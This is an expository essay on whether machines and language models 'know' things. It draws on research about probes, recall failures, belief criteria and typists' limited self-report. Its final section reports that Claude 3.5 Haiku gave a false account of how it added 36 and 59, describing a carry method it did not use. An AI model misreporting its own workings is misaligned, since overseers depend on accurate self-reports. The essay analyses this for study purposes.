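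Real algorithms and sensors also make mistakes, and some algorithms make random choices as they run. Halpern and Pucella treat a "Yes" from such an algorithm as evidence, and warn that the answer may be improbable even if the algorithm rarely errs. Suppose an algorithm is wrong once in a hundred times and tests for something present in one case in a thousand. In 100,000 cases, it will output "Yes" correctly 99 times and wrongly 999 times, so only about 9 per cent of its "Yes" answers will be right. A reliabilist who considered only the algorithm's 99 per cent reliability would count those few correct answers as knowledge.

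### Flint's four attempts

Halpern and Moses rely on an engineer to choose which part of a system is the processor and which situations are possible. In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), Alex Flint looked for a definition in terms of physics alone. Flint asked what it means to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system, considered four answers, and found a counterexample to each.

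His first idea was that knowledge might accumulate in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings, as a map looks like the coastline it shows. But a computer can store the same map as zeros and ones, which don't look like a coast.

His next candidate was mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Suppose 48 temperatures were equally likely before the sensor gave its reading, and the reading reduces them to three. The number of possibilities has fallen by a factor of 16, which is a gain of four bits. Mutual information is the average gain over all the readings. This measure doesn't depend on what a record looks like, so it can count the computer's map as knowledge, but it also attributes knowledge to a rock. Light from the surroundings affects electrons in the rock, so its exact state contains a great deal of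 information about whatever is nearby. The local-state definition has the same problem if someone treats the rock as a processor and its exact physical state as its local state.

Flint then tried counting only information in digital form, which would exclude the rock's electrons. But by this measure, a video camera that records continuously would accumulate far more knowledge than a person in the same place, although the person can understand the scene and act in it much better.

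In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint also rejected effect on action as the test of knowledge. Under this test, knowledge accumulates as a system's actions become more closely fitted to its particular surroundings. The test looks better than the earlier ones because the rock and the camera don't do anything with their information. But someone might map a coastline and lose the map before anyone has used it, and it seems wrong to say that she gained no knowledge while drawing it.

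This counterexample works only if knowledge requires the actions to take place. On Ryle's view, someone can have knowledge and never use it. The map-maker could have steered by her map, and the thermostat with cut wires could have controlled the heating if someone had reconnected it. If knowledge is information that could guide action, both cases count as knowledge.

But this makes it harder to exclude the rock. With good enough instruments and enough time, someone might recover information from the rock's electrons and act on it. To exclude the rock, a definition needs to limit how much work it can take to get the information out. Algorithmic knowledge needs a similar limit to exclude a program that would take billions of years to factor a number. There may be no single right limit. A historian with several years can learn a lot from ten thousand hours of film that would be of little use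 to a pilot with a minute to decide.

### Knowledge or a borrowed word

Halpern and Moses write that there is "no unique 'correct' answer" to what it means for a processor to know something, and that the best definition depends on the application. The local-state definition still requires knowledge to be true, but it drops belief and replaces justification with a guarantee that the processor couldn't be in its present state if the statement were false. This is stricter than most reliabilists would be, since one possible exception rules out knowledge. The definition is much less demanding in another respect, because the processor never has to use the information or even be able to use it.

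For simple cases like the sensor, this technical use of "know" is close to the ordinary one. By Craig's standard, the sensor is a good informant about the temperature. But the two uses can differ widely, as they do with the factors of 8,051. If someone says that a person knows the factors, we expect her to be able to name them. If an engineer says the same of a processor, we learn only that a reasoner with unlimited time could work them out from what it stores. Because the statement doesn't give the same information about the machine as about the person, "know" is a technical term here by McCarthy's own condition for legitimacy.

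*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* similarly distinguishes "ideal" knowledge, which is useful for specifying how a system should behave, from the knowledge that a processor can compute and use. Algorithmic knowledge, with a sound algorithm and a sensible time limit, is closer to the ordinary meaning of "knowledge". Knowing the factors in this sense means being able to give the right answer when asked, which is close to what Ryle meant by a capacity. Searle would still say that "know" applies only figuratively, because the answer means nothing to the machine. A reliabilist would first ask whether the machine has any beliefs. If storing something as true is enough for belief, as Buckwalter and colleagues hold, a machine that stores the answer and relies on it in later calculations may know it in the ordinary sense.

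## Language models that hold facts they do not state

An engineer can read what a simple processor stores by opening its memory, but nobody can read a language model this way, because what it has taken from its training text is spread across billions of numbers, called weights, which do not each stand for a fact. Researchers must infer what the model stores from its answers or from its internal activity while it runs. Sometimes the two disagree, and the model then seems to hold a fact that it does not state.

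### How a model produces an answer

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it uses tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words.) It turns each word of the text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which combine information from different words. A program then picks the next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the words that actually came next in a huge collection of text become more probable. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", after which a trained model makes "Paris" the most probable word.

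Much of the training text states facts, so a model that predicts it well can also answer many questions. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) report in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* that researchers most commonly say a model knows a fact if it can correctly answer the corresponding question. This definition relies on a test of performance, and a single question is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact.

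A wrong answer may come from the way the program picks words. Suppose someone asks who wrote a novel, and the model gives "John" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Mary" 0.4. After "John", it divides the probability among many surnames, and the most likely, "Smith", gets only 0.3. After "Mary", it gives "Shelley" 0.9. The full answer "Mary Shelley" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and "John Smith" has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A program that always picks the most likely next word will still write "John Smith". A program that picks words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, may give different answers to the same question.

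A model's right answer can be luck. Ye and colleagues point out that text from 2020 names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister and text from 2022 names Rishi Sunak. Training on both makes each answer more probable, so the model may give either.

A right answer may also come from an ability too narrow to count as knowing the fact. Researchers can alter a model's weights so that it names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft. If the model had absorbed this false claim, it should also change its answer to the question of which college the founder of Microsoft attended. Ye and colleagues cite a test in which the best method of altering one model produced the new answer 99.7 per cent of the time, but the model answered only 6.9 per cent of the follow-up questions correctly. Its ability was as narrow as that of E.P., the amnesic patient who could complete only the exact sentences he had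 practised.

### Ranking the possible answers

To avoid relying on one answer, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look at how a model scores many possible answers to the same question. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count the pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked properly / (number of correct answers × number of incorrect answers)

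A question can have several correct answers. For example, "NYC" and "New York City" name the same place. Two correct and five incorrect answers make ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the correct answer scores higher in nine of them, K is 0.9. Random scores would give about 0.5 on average.

K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to words. One external score is the probability of producing the answer, and another adjusts that probability for the answer's length. A third is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to the question is correct. An internal score may use any of the activity inside the model. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external one.

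Their internal score came from a probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of a model's internal activity. The model processed a question and a proposed answer, and the probe turned a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer into a probability that the answer was correct. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so it would learn how activity differs between right and wrong answers without learning the facts in the test.

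The researchers asked three fairly small models with public weights, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, roughly 1,700 questions about who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote particular books. These questions have one right answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. If the model had not produced the standard answer, they added it to the list to see how it would score.

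Gemma's scores for one question, about which company produces the Volvo B58, show how much the measures can differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
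| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked properly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", and in 1,000 attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses". The probe still ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues call a K of 1 perfect knowledge, which seems too strong here because K measures only the order of the answers, not the gaps between them. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it put "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group".

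The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. Its average relative lead over the best external score was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The lead was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, because asking Llama whether an answer was true already worked well. A model can often recognise an answer that it is unlikely to produce.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. This fell to 7.2 per cent when the researchers also required that the model had given no other wording of the correct answer and had less than a 1 per cent chance of producing the standard one.

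The probe's training makes it unlikely that it favoured the added answers simply because they looked unlike the model's own. Its examples of correct answers were the model's own preferred answers, and its examples of wrong ones were generated by picking words more randomly. If the probe had only learned to tell likely answers from unlikely ones, it would have ranked the added answers near the bottom.

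Using the probe to choose one answer from each list of 1,000 also raised the models' accuracy slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Even if the standard answer had always been on the list, accuracy would have reached only 32.0 per cent, because the probe would still have ranked a wrong answer first for most questions.

### Encoding a fact and recalling it

Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, so the models might have produced some of the missing answers in another context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is based on this difference between contexts. The study uses only what models write, so it could include commercial models whose internal activity outsiders cannot see.

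The researchers collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the opening of the article, cut off just before the answer. In one task the model had to continue the sentence, and in another it had to answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the model's gradable answers to at least one of these tasks were correct. The model had to answer without reasoning first, so that it couldn't easily work out the answer.

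To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer each of four questions correctly most of the time without seeing the article. Two ask where Oasis played their first gig, in different wordings, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. If the model has encoded the fact but fails any of the four, the study calls that a failure of recall.

The study tested 13 models: versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and four sizes of Google's smaller Gemma 3. Each model gave eight answers to each task, more than four million in all. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, these models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. In the Gemma family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 per cent in the smallest model to 23 per cent in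 the largest, while recall failures became more common.

Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Most models also found questions harder when they reversed the order in which the article named the two things. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. But when models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder. They had evidently learned the connection between Oasis and the Boardwalk in both directions, even if they could not always produce the name.

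Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of these six tasks would count as having encoded 99 per cent of the facts and as knowing only 66 per cent, even though the tasks were equally hard. The tasks are not really independent, so this doesn't explain the results away, but the headline figures do overstate how much more often a model succeeds with the article than without it.

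The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the models had encoded the missing facts. Models designed to write out their reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reverse questions, and it reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from about 9 percentage points to 2. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed on 11 or 12 per cent of the facts.

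Reasoning helps language models answer even one-step questions, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" Calderon and colleagues conclude that it mostly helps a model find what it has stored, as thinking of related things can help a person with a name on the tip of her tongue. Reasoning made the answers more consistent, which counts against the idea that it helps by varying them and giving a model more chances to hit on the right one. The researchers do not think that the models usually deduced the answer from other facts, though they admit that deduction would also work better for encoded facts, since a model that lacks one fact often lacks related ones.

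Calderon and colleagues suggest that other questions might draw out the hidden knowledge reported in *Inside-Out*. Their suggestion refines that paper, which shares three authors with their own. On this reading, the wrong context keeps a model from stating a fact, as panic kept Kate from stating the date. Researchers could test this by giving Gemma the opening of an article about the Volvo B58 and seeing whether it produces "Volvo Buses". If no context produced the answer, the probe would be the only evidence that Gemma holds the fact.

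### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may find information in a model that plays no part in how the model works, just as a forester can tell a tree's age from its rings even though the tree does nothing with their number. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that being able to decode information from a model's internal activity does not show that the model uses it. The rock whose electrons carry traces of everything nearby raised the same problem for attempts to define knowledge as information.

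A probe can also mislead if it is complex enough to learn to solve the problem itself. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using a simple probe and keeping the tested facts out of its training. A probe may also detect something that only tends to accompany truth, such as the model's uncertainty. This could be enough to sort single statements into true and false, since uncertainty may reveal that an answer is wrong without pointing to the right one. It is harder to use such a signal to rank a correct answer above many plausible alternatives to the same question. Even with these precautions, a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information.

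The best way to test whether a model uses the information in its internal activity is to change that activity and see whether the output changes to match. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and others on a model that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody had shown it the board, but the researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its activity. When they altered that activity, the model's predictions changed, so the predictions depended at least partly on its record of the board.

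In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried something similar with facts in an older language model called GPT-J. Budding explains that they first disrupted the model's activity until it no longer completed a sentence correctly. They then restored the activity piece by piece and found that the parts that brought back the right word were mostly in the middle layers. They changed weights there so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change also appeared when the prompt was worded differently, and it largely left unrelated facts alone. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that a person walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

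These results are good evidence that something inside the model affects many sentences about the same fact, but weaker evidence about where the fact is. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the places Meng's method had picked out. A successful edit shows that new information at a certain point can control the answer, but the old information may have been somewhere else or in several places.

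The corresponding experiment for the facts in *Inside-Out* would shift Gemma's activity in the direction that the probe associates with correct answers. If Gemma then became more likely to call "Volvo Buses" true and "BMW Group" false, that would show that this direction can guide its judgements. Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose between answers, which shows that people can use the information but not that Gemma does.

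### When a stored fact counts as a belief

On most accounts, knowledge requires belief. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state should usually match the truth on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed. It can be wrong sometimes, but a state that matched the truth no better than chance would hardly represent what the model takes to be true. Coherence means that the state should respect logical relations, so it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. Uniformity means that the state should work the same way across subjects. If researchers needed one probe for record labels and an unrelated one for geography, they might have found two local patterns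 instead of a general mark of what the model takes to be true. Use means that the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

*Inside-Out* offers good evidence that a model's hidden information is accurate, but less evidence that it is coherent or that the model uses it. When the question was who makes the B58, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" a score of 0.080, although both counted as correct and anyone who accepts one should accept the other. These scores don't look very coherent, though one example is little evidence about the whole. The more thoroughly a fact is hidden from a model's output, the harder it is to show that the model uses it. The evidence for belief is therefore weakest in the study's most striking cases, where the model never produced the answer. For example, if we go by what Gemma is inclined to write, it believes that BMW makes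 the B58.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) study belief only through behaviour. They ask whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, can predict its other answers about that case. If it can, they think it is useful to describe that number as the model's degree of belief.

They used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They gave nine models up to 500 cases of each kind and asked for 16 responses to each case. Three were judgements of probability, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. If z is the degree of belief, the model of each decision was

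logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The requirement that β be positive means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could in principle encode any pattern of behaviour, and predicting well would prove little.

For the most capable models, the number inferred from all of a model's other responses correctly predicted which of two cases would get the higher response roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable. For the best models, the probability the model stated when asked predicted its responses nearly as well as the inferred number did.

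Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might have to say yes if the probability was above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to accept a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Someone who wants the best average result should say yes above one third in all three. The weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability, while the strongest model largely treated the three alike. For strong models, the equation's predictions remained accurate even when the researchers had fitted it to other wordings and other kinds of case.

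This is strong evidence that the models behave coherently, and somewhat uniformly across subjects. It also distinguishes them from McCarthy's thermostat, which does only one thing, because they gave connected responses to problems as different as a medical decision and a bet.

The study does not show that the beliefs were true, and it did not examine the models' internal workings. It concerned judgements about uncertain cases, which a model may form on the spot, rather than facts stored in training. In another experiment, two models wrote out several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and then gave probabilities. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which line of reasoning came before. Such a belief depends partly on the particular run of the model, while the fact that Oasis played at the Boardwalk is stored in the weights and available to every run. Smolin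 and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Tacit knowledge, instrumental knowledge or none

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Philosophers who accept the same experimental results can therefore disagree about whether language models know anything. But some of their positions include claims that experiments could overturn.

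Budding's account is the easiest to test. She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. A system has such knowledge of a rule or fact if the rule describes a structure inside it that causes its behaviour, even though nobody could read the rule directly from that structure. Davies set three requirements in 1990. The inputs and outputs must mean something. Inputs that concern the same fact must share a property that the system can respond to. Most importantly, a common cause inside the system must lead from all those inputs to their outputs. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately might give the same answers as one with a common cause, but it would have no tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

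Davies thought that neural networks could not meet these requirements, because their internal pattern for a word such as "coffee" varies with the words around it. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models give similar patterns to words and sentences with similar meanings, and she thinks this similarity is enough to send them through the same process. She cites Meng's experiment as evidence for a common cause. If the Eiffel Tower facts had been separate, changing one sentence should not have affected its paraphrases.

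Evidence that edits usually changed only the exact sentence edited, or that paraphrases reach the same answer through unrelated mechanisms, would count against Budding's view. Hase's results call for caution but do not refute it, since a common cause may extend over several layers. The 6.9 per cent success rate on follow-up questions is a weaker objection than it looks, because Davies's standard is low and requires a common cause only for sentences about the same fact, not for everything that follows from it. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense, and notes that some philosophers deny that it involves belief.

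Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge". Freire and colleagues summarise this as learned statistical connections that let a model make useful predictions without the grounded understanding of concepts that people have. Yildirim and Paul also suggest that good outputs are evidence that the model has inferred the structure of a task, and that this structure may reflect how things work in the world.

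Evidence could suggest that this verdict credits models with too much knowledge or too little. If a model failed whenever a task differed slightly from its training text, it would have memorised examples without inferring any structure. The Othello model suggests the verdict credits models with too little, because it kept track of the board, which it was never shown in training. If language models turned out to have many such records of the world and to rely on them, it would be harder to maintain that their knowledge is merely instrumental. Defenders of the verdict could still say that this knowledge lacks grounding, but they would need to explain what a grounded concept enables a person to do that the model can't.

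A reliabilist can compare language models to Dretske's dog. The philosopher Ernest Sosa calls this sort of knowledge "animal knowledge", which is roughly a true belief that comes from a competence. He contrasts it with reflective knowledge, which also requires some grasp of how one knows. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that the models reliably pass on information that people have already justified by reflection, but have no access to those justifications. Hila reserves the word "knowledge" for beliefs with reflective justification, and so concludes that the models know nothing in that sense.

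The most obvious evidence that a model lacks animal knowledge is that its answers are unreliable. The small models in *Inside-Out* got only about a fifth of the questions right, so even their correct answers are hard to count as knowledge unless something distinguishes them as more trustworthy than the rest. GPT-5 does much better with popular facts than with rare ones, so a reliabilist may say it knows only the popular ones. It is harder to judge whether a model knows a hidden fact, because the process that produces Gemma's answers about the B58 is unreliable, and the process that produces the probe's ranking is partly the researchers' work. Hila's conclusion would be in doubt if a model could give the real grounds for an answer and drop the answer when those grounds failed, but a model's reports about its own workings are uncertain evidence that it can do this.

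In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. They object, among other things, that Yildirim and Paul treat language models as agents, when these systems are only models. A map can be an accurate model of a coast, and a sailor can learn from it, but the map doesn't know where the rocks are. On this view, a probe that ranks answers correctly is like a better way of reading the map, and showing that a language model stores more facts than it states would not show that it knows them.

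The comparison with a map is less apt for a model that uses its stored information to produce new answers, because a map has no process that combines a rock's position with a ship's course. Intervention experiments show that changing a stored fact changes what the model writes, which suggests that the model uses what it stores. But Goddu and colleagues could accept this and still say that a weather simulation also computes with its data without knowing that it will rain.

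If the objection is that only agents know things, the relevant evidence would concern agency. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can work somewhat independently toward goals people set for it, but without intentions like ours. If such a system acted on a stored fact and corrected it when it turned out to be wrong, it would have what Haugeland said written sentences lack. Someone who still denied that the system knew the fact would have to say what more an agent needs. If they said a living body or conscious experience, no result about what a language model stores, recalls or uses could count against their denial.

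## Typists and a language model that misdescribe how they work

Hila argued that language models lack reflective knowledge because they have no access to the grounds for what they write. Researchers can test this by asking a model how it reached an answer and comparing its account with what they find inside it. Skilled people often do badly on a similar test, and psychologists have long disagreed about what to conclude from their failures.

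### The blank keyboard

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, gave 100 people a short typing test, then 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard. The typists averaged 72 words a minute, or about six keystrokes a second, with 94 per cent accuracy, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013). On the blank keyboard, they placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly. They put 22.3 per cent of the letters (about six) in the wrong place and forgot the rest (about five), according to The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013).

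That is a poor score for people who use the layout every day, but someone who filled in the letters at random would get only one right on average.

In another experiment, Snyder and colleagues highlighted one key at a time on a picture of a blank keyboard and asked which letter it was. Typists named about 55 per cent correctly on the first try, and just over 65 per cent when they could mime typing on the picture.

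Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, and Matthew Crump explain such results by dividing typing into two processes. An "outer loop" turns ideas into words and passes them to an "inner loop", which turns each word into keystrokes. Only the inner loop has information about where the keys are. When someone asks a typist where the N is, she answers with the outer loop, which works without that information. To find the key, she may have to type "now" on the table and look at her finger.

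Snyder and colleagues had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places, and then fill in a blank one. After about two hours of practice, the typists placed about 17 letters correctly, about as many as they did for the ordinary keyboard, which they had used for about 12 years. Psychologists had usually assumed that people learn a skill consciously, step by step, and lose track of the steps as it becomes automatic. If so, the typists should have known the Dvorak keyboard, on which they were beginners, better than the ordinary one.

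The learners could report about two-thirds of the new layout after two hours, so Logan went too far in concluding that typists can't know much about what they are doing because they never learn it consciously. The result still counts against the idea that typists begin by memorising the whole keyboard and later forget it. Logan remembers having to memorise it in a typing class as a boy, so people who learned that way might be able to report more of it.

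### Two requirements for a report test

The typing test is a performance test and the blank keyboard is a report test. A gap between the two scores seems to show that the typists have knowledge they cannot report. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argue that such a gap proves this only if the report test meets two requirements.

- **The information criterion:** the report test must ask for the same information that produces the performance.
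- **The sensitivity criterion:** the report test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. In practice, it should be at least as good at detecting that knowledge as the performance test is.

Shanks and St. John start by assuming that people have a single store of conscious knowledge, which they draw on for both tests. If someone performs well and reports nothing, the simplest explanation is that the report test missed some of that knowledge. To rule this out, an experimenter should make the two tests as similar as possible and change only the instructions.

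They apply both criteria to an experiment that Pawel Lewicki and colleagues published in 1987. A target appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen, and people pressed a button to show which. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7, when people had to find it among many other digits. Over thousands of sets, people found the seventh target faster and faster, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. Nobody could state a rule or even say which four trials mattered.

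But people could have become faster without learning a whole rule. If the target was in quarter A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. Someone who noticed only this would have responded faster and could have told the experimenters about it. Lewicki and colleagues would still have classed her as unaware, because they counted only complete sequences. Their test therefore failed the information criterion. It probably also failed the sensitivity criterion, because it took away the screen, the keys and the rapid sequence of responses that might have reminded her of the pattern.

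Shanks and St. John discuss one experiment that avoided this kind of comparison. In 1988 Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent had people try to make a simulated person on a computer friendly. They numbered its possible attitudes from 1, very unfriendly, to 12, loving. If the user chose attitude I, the computer's attitude was

O = I − 2 + r

where r was −1, 0 or 1 at random. In a harder version, I was the attitude the user had chosen on the previous turn. People could describe the easier rule accurately but not the harder one. Hayes and Broadbent then changed −2 to +2. This disrupted people more on the harder version, unless they also had to produce random letters or digits, in which case it disrupted them more on the easier version. A difference in sensitivity between two tests could not easily explain such a reversal, so it was good evidence for two separate learning systems. But Green and Shanks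 failed to reproduce it in 1993. In their experiment the change had about the same effect on both versions, with or without the extra task.

Twenty years after the original review, Newell and Shanks added two more requirements in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Factors that don't affect performance, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the report, and the experimenter should ask for it during the task or as soon as possible afterwards. They found little convincing evidence that unconscious factors influence decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that nobody had established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but worried that readers would conclude that there are no unconscious influences and never could be.

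Asking during the task is not always better. In one study of learned associations, people seemed to be aware of 18 per cent of the associations when tested only afterwards, but of 77 per cent when the experimenters had also asked about them during learning. The questions had drawn their attention to what they were learning.

### What the typists could report

The blank keyboard task does not clearly meet the information criterion. Typists have to show where each letter is on a plan of the keyboard, but typing may depend on which finger to move and how far to move it from the previous key. Similarly, a person who can walk home but can't draw a map of the route may still be able to give directions. It would be fairer to ask typists which finger they use for a letter and which way it moves. The task with highlighted keys comes no closer to meeting the criterion, because typists have to name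 the letter at a given position, whereas when typing they start with the letter and find the position.

The typists probably also knew more than the test could detect. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, Liu, Crump and Logan (2010) asked people to judge the direction from one key to another. Some imagined the keyboard, some looked at one, and some typed the two letters first. Those who only imagined it made larger errors and took longer than the others. In Snyder and colleagues' experiment, typists who mimed also did better than those who kept still. So typists can report some knowledge that a pencil-and-paper test misses if they can move their fingers.

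The comparison is also unfair to the report test because the 94 per cent that typists score on a real keyboard depends partly on cues that a picture lacks. Crump and Logan found that typists make many more errors when they lose the feel of the keys.

A typist's report is harder to interpret if she gives it after moving her fingers. She may have known all along that the N is on the bottom row, or she may have just found out by watching where her finger went. Shanks and St. John point out the same problem with a person who has learned to expect an electric shock after a tone. If she notices herself sweating when she hears the tone, she may work out that a shock is coming. Her report would then be correct, but it wouldn't show that she was aware of the connection when she learned it.

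These experiments show that most typists have no complete mental picture of the keyboard to consult, but typists might still be able to describe what guides their fingers if asked the right questions. Even when they mimed typing, typists scored well below their accuracy on a real keyboard, and part of that difference may be impossible to put into words. None of this is a reason to deny that they know how to type. Stanley and Krakauer, who think skill requires knowledge of facts, could add that a typist also knows where the N is, because she can press the key and say, "It's here."

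### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared a language model's account of its arithmetic with what happened inside it. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that researchers can label by what activates them, and traced how some features influenced others as the model worked out an answer.

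When the model added 36 and 59, it did so along two paths at once:

- One path worked with rough sizes. It combined a number in the thirties with a number near 60 and produced an estimate of the total.
- The other path worked out the last digit exactly. It contained a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5.

A reviewer of the paper, the blogger ht0324, compares features like this one to the multiplication tables that children memorise.

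The model needs both paths to get the answer. Suppose the rough path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the other path gives a last digit of 5. Only 95 fits, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path only narrowed the total to between 80 and 99, both 85 and 95 would fit, and the model would sometimes be wrong by ten.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and added the tens to get 95. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that the model had used this method, which people learn at school. The model used the rough estimate, rather than a carried one, to determine whether the total was in the eighties or the nineties.

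The account is partly right, since the last digit did come from the 6 and the 9. But the model misdescribed how it got the 9 in 95.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations can leave out part of what the model does. Their analysis of addition also covers only one model of an older generation, and others add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds using circular representations of numbers. Llama uses the same mechanism to work out that six months after August is February.

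### Applying the two requirements to the model

The question "How did you get that?" may not meet the information criterion. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants a method that justifies the answer, and the school method does justify 95. If the model took the question this way, its reply was correct but didn't tell the researchers what they wanted to know. They could have asked whether the model estimated the total before it settled the last digit. Similarly, the blank keyboard may have tested the typists on a map that they don't use.

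The sensitivity criterion is harder to apply, because it assumes that both tests draw on a single store of conscious knowledge, and nobody has established that a language model has one. We can apply a weaker version and ask whether the test was a fair way to elicit whatever information the model had about its own processing. It probably was not. The model produces the sum by one process and the explanation by another, and its training put little pressure on it to connect them. Anthropic's summary of the work suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums "in its head".

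The false account doesn't show that the model has information about its method that it can't report. It may have no such information, because the two paths add the numbers correctly whether or not any other part of the model keeps track of those paths.

The false account doesn't show that the model doesn't know the sum, either. An examiner should test whether it knows how to add by giving it other sums, changing the wording and seeing whether it notices a wrong total. If asked how she knows that 7 + 5 is 12, an adult who remembers the answer might explain it by counting on from 7. She still knows the answer, even though she didn't get it that way.

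On many internalist views, to know something, a person must have good reasons for believing it and must believe it because of those reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku could give a good reason for answering 95, but that reason did not produce its answer. People also often give their reasons afterwards, so whether this rules out knowledge depends on how strictly an internalist applies the second condition to them.

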